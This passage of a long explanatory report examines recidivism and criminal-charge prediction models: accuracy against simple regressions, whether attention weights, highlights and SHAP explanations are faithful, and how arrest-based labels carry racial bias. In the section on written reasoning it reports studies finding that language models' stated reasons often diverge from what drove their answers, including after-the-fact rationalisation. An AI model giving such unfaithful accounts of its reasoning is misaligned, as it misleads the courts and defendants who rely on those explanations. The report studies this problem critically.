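An AUC of 0.70 is well above chance, but it means that the tool wrongly ranks three in ten pairs of people in which one had the predicted outcome and the other did not. The widest range of AUCs, from 0.42 (worse than random guessing) to 0.82, narrows when small studies are excluded, so both extremes are probably partly due to luck.

AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. If a tool halved everybody's probability, its AUC wouldn't change, but a judge who read "20 percent" for a person whose risk was really 40 percent would be badly misled. A tool has good *calibration* if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

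### Two inputs against a commercial tool

The best-known challenge to complicated prediction tools is *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). It compared COMPAS's existing scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with predictions by 400 people recruited online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of defendants, with facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier convictions. The outcome to predict was rearrest within two years, which is not quite the same as a new charge. The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time.

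Dressel and Farid also fitted a *logistic regression*, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It was 66.6 percent accurate with the seven facts that the participants saw, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). With only age and the number of previous convictions, it did about as well as COMPAS. They then tried more complicated algorithms, but none improved on the version with two inputs, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

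Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, argue that the study gave its participants two unfair advantages. It showed them almost nothing except known risk factors, whereas a judge has to find these in a thick file full of irrelevant and sometimes prejudicial material. It also told them after every guess whether they were right, which judges almost never learn. Holsinger and colleagues add that COMPAS did beat the participants by a small but statistically significant margin.

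Lin and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants and four sets of records. They replicated the original result on the original data, with accuracy of 64 percent for people who received feedback, 65 percent for COMPAS and 68 percent for a logistic regression. On the violent crime data, where rearrest was much rarer, people reached 83 percent with feedback and only 60 percent without it, while COMPAS reached 89 percent. The participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

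So untrained people match the software only in favourable conditions. These experiments don't undermine the separate claim about two inputs, but equivant, the maker of COMPAS, has challenged it. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company objects that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample for validation. It also disputes their statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, because most of those are "needs factors" that don't enter the risk score. The first objection has some merit, since a formula fitted to Broward County's own records may predict better there than a tool sold to courts in many places. The second makes the result easier to believe, because if the risk score comes from only a few inputs, it is not surprising that two of the best can nearly match it.

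More recent work on the same data is consistent with this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper mainly about combining human and machine judgments, reports an AUC of 0.72 on the 1,000 test cases for a logistic regression that uses only age and the number of earlier adult crimes. That is near the top of the range for pretrial tools.

### Giving flexible models a fair chance

COMPAS is a simple formula, or close to one, so outperforming it is weak evidence of how well neural networks predict. A forecasting competition run by the US National Institute of Justice gives a better comparison. More than 70 teams predicted which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested for a new offence in their first, second and third years. The winners used a range of methods, including regression and neural networks, and did substantially better than basic models built on age, race and gender. But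 the winners also had much more information than the basic models used, so the gain might have come from the data, the methods or both.

One prize-winner separated the two. Zopluoglu (2022), in *Forecasting Recidivism*, compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. XGBoost isn't a neural network, but like one it can find thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum would miss. Zopluoglu also added hundreds of facts about the areas where people lived, from poverty to lottery sales. The results for 7,807 people in their first year were:

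| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | The competition's own variables | 0.708 |
| XGBoost | All 644 variables | 0.702 |
| Logistic regression | All 644 variables | 0.704 |
| Logistic regression | 56 variables and their 1,540 pairings | 0.705 |

The choice of method and the extra data made almost no difference. Zopluoglu suspects that the area data might have helped more if the competition had given people's locations precisely. With a cut-off of 50 percent, XGBoost found 22.6 percent of the people who were rearrested, and 59 percent of those it flagged were rearrested. With a cut-off of 70 percent, 82 percent of those it flagged were rearrested, but it found only 1.2 percent of all the people who were rearrested. Zopluoglu, who won $13,000 with the models, calls them "mediocre at best" and writes that nobody should use them to make decisions about individual lives.

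A later study, *Transparent and bias-resilient AI framework for recidivism prediction* (Cavus, Benli and colleagues, 2025), claims an advantage for deep learning. It reports 75 percent accuracy for a neural network and 73 percent for a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The data are 49,446 records from California's public register of sex offenders, an odd choice for predicting recidivism. The average age is 62, only 3,920 records have a year of last conviction, and at least one person's last release is dated 2100.

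The test results are odder. Cavus and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the records for validation, or about 9,889. Yet their table of correct and incorrect predictions adds up to 27,834 cases, almost exactly half of them reoffenders, although the paper describes non-reoffenders as far more numerous in such data. (The text gives the total as 25,834, which doesn't match the table. The table works out to 73.8 percent accuracy.)

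The likely explanation is a technique called SMOTE, which evens out the groups by adding made-up records to the smaller one. Each made-up record falls somewhere between two similar real ones. This is reasonable for training data, but the paper describes doing it before splitting the data into training and test sets. The test set therefore probably includes made-up records, some of them blends of real records the network was trained on.

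Even without that problem, a test in which half the people reoffend can't show how well the model would do when few of them do. In the table, the network flags 77 percent of the reoffenders and 29 percent of the others. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 reoffend, it would flag 77 reoffenders and 261 others, so only 23 percent of its flags would be right. Its accuracy would be about 72 percent, while predicting that nobody reoffends would be 90 percent accurate. A two-point lead over a random forest in such a balanced test is weak evidence that depth helps.

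### Why a short record leaves little to find

The evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They suggest that the inputs may explain this. Flexible methods gain the most from data with many dimensions and complicated patterns, such as text, images and sound, but risk assessment typically uses only a handful of inputs.

Sorting people into five age bands and five bands for earlier convictions makes 25 groups. With 6,000 past cases, the average group has 240 people, enough to estimate roughly what share were rearrested. No model given only these bands, however deep, can do better than looking up the right share for each group. Those shares probably fall with age and rise with convictions, a pattern that a weighted sum can already describe quite well.

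Adding layers to a model can't fix the remaining errors. If 40 percent of people with identical inputs are rearrested, the most accurate prediction for each of them is "no", which will be wrong for 40 in every 100. The model must give two men with the same inputs the same prediction, even if one is about to start a job and the other is about to lose his home. To distinguish them, it would need information about the job and the home.

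In charge classification, which works from free text, Luo and colleagues' network clearly beat a classifier based on word counts. The evidence on criminal records doesn't show nearly as large an advantage for neural models over simpler ones.

Newark's records fall in between, since they contain sequences of bookings over up to twenty years. An LSTM could in principle learn a pattern that a count of convictions doesn't capture, such as shorter and shorter gaps between arrests. But an analyst can also calculate the time since the last booking, or the number of bookings in the past year, and add these to a regression. The LSTM would predict better than that regression only if the order of events mattered in ways that nobody had thought to include as variables.

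If the available information is what limits accuracy, new kinds of information should help more than new kinds of model, and there are some signs of this. In the Georgia competition, data on employment and drug tests during parole became available for the second year. Jobs per year and the share of days employed ranked highest among Zopluoglu's important inputs, and the AUC rose to 0.734. Some of that rise may reflect a change in the group, because people rearrested in the first year were no longer included. In the third year, the AUC fell back to 0.693.

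Adding text to background facts may improve predictions. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) describes predictions based on messages written by people in women's and men's correctional units. Language models converted the messages into numbers, and adding these to the background facts raised the AUC by 23 percent for the women and 29 percent for the men. Models trained further on the messages reached AUCs of 0.70 to 0.72, up to 35 percent higher than with the background facts alone. This implies that those facts gave an AUC as low as about 0.53, barely better than chance. The neural networks were useful for processing the messages, but in the first experiment a form of logistic regression made the predictions. The best AUC is no higher than the 0.72 achieved with age and prior crimes in Broward County, although the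 two populations are too different for a direct comparison.

Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, use neural networks to predict what will happen at the next hearing in a case, such as a guilty plea or the setting of bail. Their data cover 2,533 cases from an American city and include clerks' notes as well as charges and earlier cases. The newer design again brought no gain. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached a micro-F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.59 for a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Random guessing based on how common each outcome was reached 0.18. All three methods were given the number of outcomes to name at each hearing, which made the task easier.

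The transformer beat a smaller network at predicting how a case would end, by 0.57 to 0.49. But the transformer had the full history of the case up to the last hearing, while the smaller network had only what was known at the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the design and how much from the extra information. None of the baselines was a simple formula with the same inputs as the transformer. For Newark, it would take little work to fit a logistic regression to each person's age, number of bookings and months since the last one, and compare its AUC with the LSTM's on the same people.

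## Do the explanations show what the model relied on?

Even if a network predicts well, the explanation of its predictions may be wrong. People need the explanation because they can't understand the network by reading it, so they can't check the explanation that way either. Researchers instead change something, such as a word in the input or a weight inside the network, and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

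### Attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested bidirectional LSTMs with attention weights, the design that Khan and colleagues used on Newark's records. The tasks, which included classifying film reviews as positive or negative and finding diagnoses in hospital notes, did not involve crime. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving them to different words should change the prediction.

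For the first check, Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by attention and by two other measures. *Leave-one-out* deletes a word and records how much the output changes. The *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTM, the average tau between attention and gradient was 0.37 on film reviews and ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. For a simpler network, which processes each word separately before taking the weighted average, it was about 0.65 on the reviews and ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across the tasks. Most words in a text hardly matter, so their order in a ranking is largely noise. This noise could lower tau, but it would have affected the simpler network too.

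For the second check, they froze the trained network and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, then used a program to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the search moved a high weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Many other texts gave similar results. The main exception was the hospital notes of people with diabetes, where a few words are nearly enough to determine the diagnosis and moving the weights did change the output.

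The three-booking record from earlier, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, shows how this can happen. The summary is a weighted average of the states, so the final score is a weighted average of the scores that each state would give on its own:

score = Σ_t α_t (w · h_t + b)

w and b are the settings of the last layer. Suppose the three states would score 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 on their own. Their weighted average is 1.99, which converts to a probability of 88 percent. Reversing the weights, so that the last booking gets 0.67, changes the probability to 89 percent. The largest weight is now on a different booking, but the prediction barely changes. If the states had scored 2, −1 and 0 instead, reversing the weights would have lowered the probability from 75 percent to just under 50.

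LSTMs tend to produce the first pattern, because each state already contains information from the rest of the sequence. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the states' directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. On film reviews the figure was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for random directions. They also found that the weights often didn't look sensible. On one set of business reviews, punctuation made up 11 percent of the text but received 29 percent of the attention.

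### The reply, and what later tests found

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. They argued that a trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and might never produce the weights that the search found. The search also had a lot of freedom because it could choose different weights for each review, and the average review has 179 words. They added that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

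They set up a harder test by training a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on film reviews, where the copy reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights were less extreme than those from Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that looks at words one at a time. This network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copy's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

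This is good evidence against calling the weights arbitrary, but a word can be useful for the task without being what a particular LSTM relied on. The successful copy seems more important for a court because it means two networks could give a defendant the same prediction and highlight different reasons for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say this should give pause to researchers who want one faithful interpretation.

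Their simplest check, which is also the easiest to repeat on a charge model, was to force all the attention weights to be equal and retrain the network. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could hardly explain the network's predictions there. On the diabetes notes, it fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Later tests of LSTMs mostly supported the critics:

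- *Different training runs.* *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that on some data the weights varied greatly with the random numbers used to start training.
- *Wrong direction.* Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model became less confident. Averaged over LSTMs and another type of network, it became more confident in 31 percent of cases on one text dataset and 28 percent on another. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether an input counted for or against the prediction. The top-ranked booking in a record could be one that lowered the person's predicted risk.
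- *More layers.* Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found that shuffling the weights cost a one-layer LSTM 13 points of F1 on film reviews, but a three-layer LSTM only 1.4 points.

Training can reduce the problem. Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty that keeps each state close to the word at its position. With the penalty, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 43 points instead of 13. The penalty lowered F1 with unshuffled weights by only about one point. They still call the method far from foolproof.

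The debate has continued for other designs. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the part of a transformer's attention that affects the output can be isolated and helps explain that output. *CVTA* (2026) describes a forecasting model for measurements taken at irregular times. Masking the three least-attended variables barely changed its error. Criminal records are also irregular series of events, so a model of them might pass such a test too. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. For a plain LSTM, though, it seems unwise to treat attention weights as reasons for a prediction unless that particular model has passed a test.

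### What a highlighted phrase can prove

A rationale looks easier to check, because one can keep only the highlighted phrases, or remove them, and run the model again. Liu and colleagues describe both tests. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of theft in Zhao's case:

| Text given to the model | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| Full description | 0.95 |
| Only "climbed", "through a back window", "took eleven phones" | 0.93 |
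| Everything except those phrases | 0.90 |

The second row shows that the rationale is enough to produce the prediction. The third shows that it isn't necessary, because the model still predicts theft from the remaining text, perhaps from the sale of the phones. Neither row shows which words the model used when it had all of them. If the last figure had fallen to 0.20, that would be better evidence that the phrases mattered, but not proof. A description with words removed is unlike anything in the training data, and the gaps themselves might change the prediction. Liu and colleagues average over three ways of removing words to limit this problem.

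A stricter design lets the model predict only from the phrases it has selected. Jain and Wallace point out that those phrases are then responsible for the output by construction. The final classifier of Chao and colleagues lacks this guarantee because it uses the full text. Even the stricter design can give misleading explanations, because the part that selects the phrases reads the full text and trains together with the part that predicts the charge. In principle, the first part could learn to select a comma in theft cases and a full stop in embezzlement cases, and the second part would learn to name the right charge from the punctuation.

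Even if a highlight correctly marks the words a model used, it doesn't show how the model used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows an image classifier's heat maps for two possible labels of the same picture, Siberian husky and flute, and the maps are nearly identical. Similarly, a highlight on "the company's warehouse" could accompany a prediction of either theft or embezzlement. It would help to show the highlights for the next most likely charge as well, so that readers can see whether they differ.

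### Dividing the credit among inputs

Feature-importance methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. Two well-known ones are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions on slightly altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

Suppose an invented model predicts future charges from three inputs. It gives a person with none of the three features a 20 percent chance of a future charge. Being under 25 adds 6 percentage points, earlier convictions add 12, and a booking in the past year adds 4. Being both under 25 and previously convicted adds another 6. A person with all three features gets 48 percent, and the method has to divide the extra 28 points among the features.

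SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

credit for i = average over all orders of [output with i and the features before it − output with only the features before it]

Age adds 6 points if it comes before the convictions and 12 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the six orders, so age gets the average, 9 points. Convictions add 12 or 18 points, also equally often, so they get 15. The recent booking adds 4 in every order, so it gets 4, and the total is 28.

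LIME would switch the features on and off and fit a weighted sum to the outputs. If it counted all eight combinations equally, it would also give 9, 15 and 4. But it gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the real person, and these mostly have both of the features that interact. Age then moves towards 12 points and convictions towards 18. In the extreme case the credits add up to 34, more than the rise they are supposed to explain. Both methods' arithmetic is correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a defendant who sees only "age: 9 points" can't tell which one was measured.

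SHAP values are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose the records also list earlier arrests, and nearly everyone with earlier convictions has earlier arrests too. One model might add 12 points for convictions, while another might add 6 for convictions and 6 for arrests. Their predictions would be the same for almost everybody, but the SHAP values would be 12 and 0 for the first model and 6 and 6 for the second (leaving aside the extra points for youth). In the second model, a person's criminal history could appear to matter less than it does because its effect is split between two inputs.

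The more inputs overlap, the more thinly the credit is split among them. If a model takes a 10-point effect of neighbourhood from ten overlapping variables, each may get about one point. An explanation that lists the top three reasons would then leave out neighbourhood, even though it matters more than age. Adding up the credit for related inputs helps, but somebody has to decide which ones belong together.

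An explanation can also credit an input that the model never uses if that input is correlated with ones it does use. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model, built to explain the first, might match its predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. The explanation would then attribute a person's high score to being black, even though the first model didn't use race. Some versions of SHAP can have a similar problem. They replace an omitted input with values typical of similar people, so a correlated input can get credit only because it helps predict the omitted one. Other versions fill in values at random, which avoids this problem but tests the model on impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with a 20-year criminal record.

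Methods such as LIME may still be better than raw attention. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study in which LIME gave good explanations of an attention-based network when the attention weights did not. Tutek and Šnajder warn that people can design explanations to hide a model's bias.

### Do charge classifiers check every element?

A different approach is to work out what a model *should* rely on and test for that. In China, nearly all criminal judges use the four-element theory, under which a crime needs all of the following:

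- *subject:* a person or organisation that can bear criminal responsibility, which for theft means someone aged 16 or over
- *object:* the property, person or interest that the law protects
- *conduct:* the harmful act
- *mental state:* intent or negligence

*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested five models against this theory. Law graduates labelled every sentence in 685 cases with the elements it concerned. The researchers then deleted all the sentences about one element. A court couldn't convict without information about a required element, so the model should switch its prediction to "innocent", an outcome included in its training data. The table shows how often each model still predicted the same charge.

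| Model | No subject | No object | No conduct | No mental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 84% | 69% | 57% | 78% |
| TopJudge (also predicts the law article and prison term) | 77% | 64% | 57% | 67% |
| FewShot (also predicts ten legal attributes) | 83% | 74% | 62% | 75% |
| BERT | 92% | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Lawformer (a language model trained on Chinese cases) | 92% | 84% | 71% | 88% |

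Only the conduct made much difference to Lawformer's confidence. When the researchers deleted any of the other three elements, its confidence in the original charge mostly stayed above 80 percent. Lawformer was also the most accurate of the five models on ordinary cases, at 91 percent, so accuracy doesn't show that a model follows the theory.

The deletion test is somewhat unfair. If a description doesn't mention Zhao's age, most lawyers would assume that Zhao is an adult. Other sentences can also imply the missing element, as when Zhao sells the phones and spends the money. The models also had few innocent cases to learn from, because An and colleagues could find only 462 and used about half of them for training.

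A second experiment avoids these problems by adding a fact that changes the correct answer. Under Chinese law, snatching property is forcible seizure, but doing so while carrying a weapon is robbery. An and colleagues added a weapon to 200 descriptions of forcible seizure. BERT still predicted forcible seizure in 14.5 percent of cases when the weapon was a knife and in 88 percent when it was a baton. Either weapon makes the crime robbery, but knives are much more common in the training cases. BERT seems to have learned a connection between knives and robbery rather than the rule about weapons.

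These results also limit what an explanation based on legal elements can show. Suppose a system names theft and lists all four elements as its grounds, but still names theft when the text about intent is removed. The list may be a correct legal analysis, but it doesn't describe how the system chose the charge. A model that has to work through the elements before it predicts is more likely to give an explanation that reflects its reasoning, though An and colleagues object that several such models, including Li and colleagues' two-layer model, leave out the subject element.

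### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasons are harder to test than a list of elements, because they read like an account of how the model reached its prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that in areas such as legal services, unfaithful reasoning could lead users to think they understand the model better than they do.

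One general test compares the written reasoning with the answer that researchers can decode from the model's internal numbers at each step. Wenkai Li and colleagues ran this test in 2026 on nine models across seven benchmarks, and the two matched at only 61.9 percent of steps, according to *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026). That paper also cites other 2026 work that found after-the-fact rationalisation in leading models.

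In their own experiment, Sadhu and colleagues asked open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters to name the legal authority behind a verdict, then kept the facts the same and swapped the authority. In one task, the models decide whether a confidentiality agreement contains a certain obligation. Each of six models was tested on 12 cases in which swapping the obligation should reverse the yes-or-no answer. The answers changed in only 50 to 67 percent of these cases, although the models named the obligation in 70 to 100 percent of their written answers across the whole task.

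This looks damning, but ordinary mistakes could produce much the same result. The models were right only 58 to 77 percent of the time on this task. Suppose a model considers the obligation each time but is right with a probability of 0.7, independently in the two versions. Its answers differ when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

That is in the middle of the observed range. Twelve cases per model are too few to tell whether a model ignored the obligation or misread the contract.

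Another of their tasks suggests that the named authority has some influence. The models had to decide whether a state had violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Swapping the article changed the verdict in 31 to 59 percent of cases, while rewording the question changed it in 14 to 23 percent. In a third task, on American precedents, the researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe", and the models' choice changed in at most 22 percent of cases. That could mean they hadn't relied on the precedent, but the surrounding text may have given them all they needed.

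So naming the right authority is weak evidence that a verdict depends on it, and nobody yet knows how weak for the strongest models. The swap would be easy to try on criminal charges. A researcher could keep Zhao's facts and ask the model separately whether they satisfy the article on theft and the article on embezzlement. The test would work best on cases the model usually gets right, so that ordinary errors don't hide the result.

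### Using a readable model instead

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on such tests. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a defendant can't tell whether their own case is one of them. She concludes that courts should use interpretable models, where the calculation itself is the explanation.

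Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate on records with meaningful inputs. She gives the example of a model with three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. The comparisons of simple and complex models on criminal records also support this. Readability can even improve accuracy, because people notice mistakes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1 percent, but understanding the results let the team correct the data and make significantly better predictions.

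Rudin also worries about errors in data entry. COMPAS collects more than 130 items. If clerks get each one wrong 1 percent of the time, 73 percent of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). That figure overstates the danger if, as equivant maintains, most items don't enter the risk score. But the company keeps its formula secret, so a defendant can't check it the way he could check three rules in a minute.

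If faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg hold, Rudin's standard may be too strict. Tutek and Šnajder contrast Rudin with Zachary Lipton, who allows that people can trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would make mistakes on the same cases. A looser standard is reasonable for an engineer looking for faults across thousands of predictions, since explanations that are right nine times in ten will reveal many of them, but it doesn't help a defendant whose explanation is wrong.

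Another reply is that a plain regression also splits the credit among correlated inputs. If a formula gives 6 points for convictions and 6 for arrests, a reader can still underestimate the role of criminal history. But the reader can see both numbers, add them up and recalculate the score without one of them.

The most convincing reply to Rudin is that her strongest evidence comes from tables of well-defined inputs, while a case description is free text. Neural networks have a clearer advantage on text, and even older classifiers based on word counts have far too many inputs to read like a score sheet. Rudin expects that researchers can build some interpretability into complex models without losing accuracy, and a charge classifier that decides each legal element separately would be a step in that direction. It would still need a network to find the elements in the text, and that network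 would have to pass tests like the one with the baton.

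## How does bias enter the predictions, and how is it measured?

An accurate explanation of what a model relied on may not reveal a bias in the outcome it learned to predict. Risk models learn from arrests or charges, because nobody has a full record of who offended. If police catch one group's offences more often than another's, the records contain *label bias*, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that models are trained as if such labels were true and learn to replicate them.

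### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose a city has 1,000 Greens and 1,000 Blues. In each group, 400 people commit one offence this year and another next year, and the other 600 commit none. Each year, police make an arrest for a random half of the Greens' offences and a random quarter of the Blues', so they arrest 200 Greens and 100 Blues.

A model predicts next year's arrests from this year's, without information about who is Green or Blue. Of the 300 people with an arrest this year, 125 have another next year, so the model gives each of them a 42 percent risk. Of the 1,700 people without an arrest this year, 175 have one next year, so each gets a 10 percent risk. Twice as many Greens as Blues get the high score. The average score is 16.6 percent for Greens and 13.4 percent for Blues, although the two groups offend equally.

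This model would pass a common check for bias. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that evaluators have declared many rearrest tools objective because the tools give the same score to any two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. But the same record doesn't always reflect the same behaviour. In the invented city, each arrest represents two offences if the person is Green and four if the person is Blue.

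Checking the scores against later arrests would make the problem worse. If police arrest 20 percent of Greens and 10 percent of Blues next year, an auditor would conclude that the model underestimates the Greens' risk and overestimates the Blues'. Adjusting the model to match the arrests would raise the Greens' scores further. Something similar may have happened in Pennsylvania. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that a risk tool built by the state's sentencing commission appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The tool may really have overestimated their risk, or police may catch white offenders less often.

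Extra information can also mislead a model. Suppose all Greens live in the north of the city and all Blues in the south, and the model now sees each person's district.

| | Chance of an arrest next year | Chance of an offence next year |
|---|---|---|
| North, arrest this year | 50% | 100% |
| South, arrest this year | 25% | 100% |
| North, no arrest this year | 12.5% | 25% |
| South, no arrest this year | 8.3% | 33% |

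With region as an input, the model predicts arrests more accurately. But among people without an arrest this year, it scores northerners higher even though southerners are more likely to offend. In the north, police catch more offenders, so a clean record is stronger evidence that someone hasn't offended. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a general result by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. They found that it is better to leave an input out if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is positively correlated with arrest and negatively with offending, or the reverse. Nobody can observe offending directly, so applying this rule requires an assumption about how the police operate.

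### How well do arrests track offending?

The evidence of label bias is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites national data in which Black people make up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users and 29 percent of drug arrests. Those figures imply nearly three times as many arrests per Black user as per non-Black user.

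Many researchers have considered arrests a much fairer measure for violent crime, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often police arrested the offender.

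| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

Police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders for every offence, contrary to the expected bias, though the gaps for murder and rape were small.

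Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Tennessee, the gap for simple assault was 20 percentage points. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Memphis had about half of the state's incidents with Black offenders but 5 percent of those with white offenders. Within each of the state's core cities, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

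Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why areas with more Black offenders have lower arrest rates. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records don't include enough about cooperation to settle this. The researchers also couldn't isolate a single effect of race by controlling for the details of each crime, because the estimated effect changed with the sample. White offenders were more likely to face arrest when the victim was white, but less likely for some crimes against Black victims.

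These results cover only crimes that police knew about, and wrongful arrests count as arrests of the offender. Nearly all Hispanic victims, and apparently most Hispanic offenders, also count as white. But the study is large enough to cast serious doubt on the idea that violent arrests are a neutral measure. It also found a problem unrelated to race. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes lead to an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests will badly underestimate how often some sex offenders reoffend.

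Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider arrest data biased against Black people well beyond drug crimes. They cite a meta-analysis in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. This is compatible with the 16-state study, because the meta-analysis concerns what officers do once they have a suspect. An officer in Memphis could be more likely to arrest a Black suspect than a white one even if most assaults in the city never lead to an arrest. The two papers' accounts of a study by Lantz and Wenger are harder to reconcile. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite it for the claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offence. Fogliato and colleagues say it found Black offenders less likely to be arrested overall, and only slightly more likely when they offended with a white person.

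The direction of label bias therefore seems to depend on the offence and the place. Tools that predict any new arrest are probably the most prone to bias against Black defendants, because low-level offences make up most arrests. The Newark study found that race received little attention weight, but this would not rule out bias even if the weights were faithful. The model in the invented city was biased even though it gave race no weight at all.

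### Leaving race out

American and British risk assessment tools generally don't use race as an input. But a *proxy*, an input that carries information about race, can have much the same effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give postcode and age as examples. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a risk score that falls with age will be higher on average for Black defendants.

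Removing every proxy isn't practical, because age is also one of the best predictors. Criminal history is the most disputed case. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss a study of a federal probation tool that gave Black people higher average scores. The researchers attributed 66 percent of the difference to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely, because they did not consider criminal history a proxy for race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai disagree, because a longer record may partly reflect more policing. Both views could be right for different parts of a record. An old conviction for armed robbery is better evidence of behaviour than three arrests for possessing cannabis, but a tool that only counts arrests doesn't distinguish between them.

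Ignoring a trait can also be unfair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a tool ignoring gender may overestimate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* warns that using police intelligence to correct for gaps in arrest data can add further racial bias.

### The COMPAS dispute

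The best-known argument about measuring bias began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article from the non-profit newsroom ProPublica. Its journalists obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked who faced new charges within two years. The article opens with two petty theft cases. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a few juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 out of 10 and had no new charges. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 and later went to prison for another theft.

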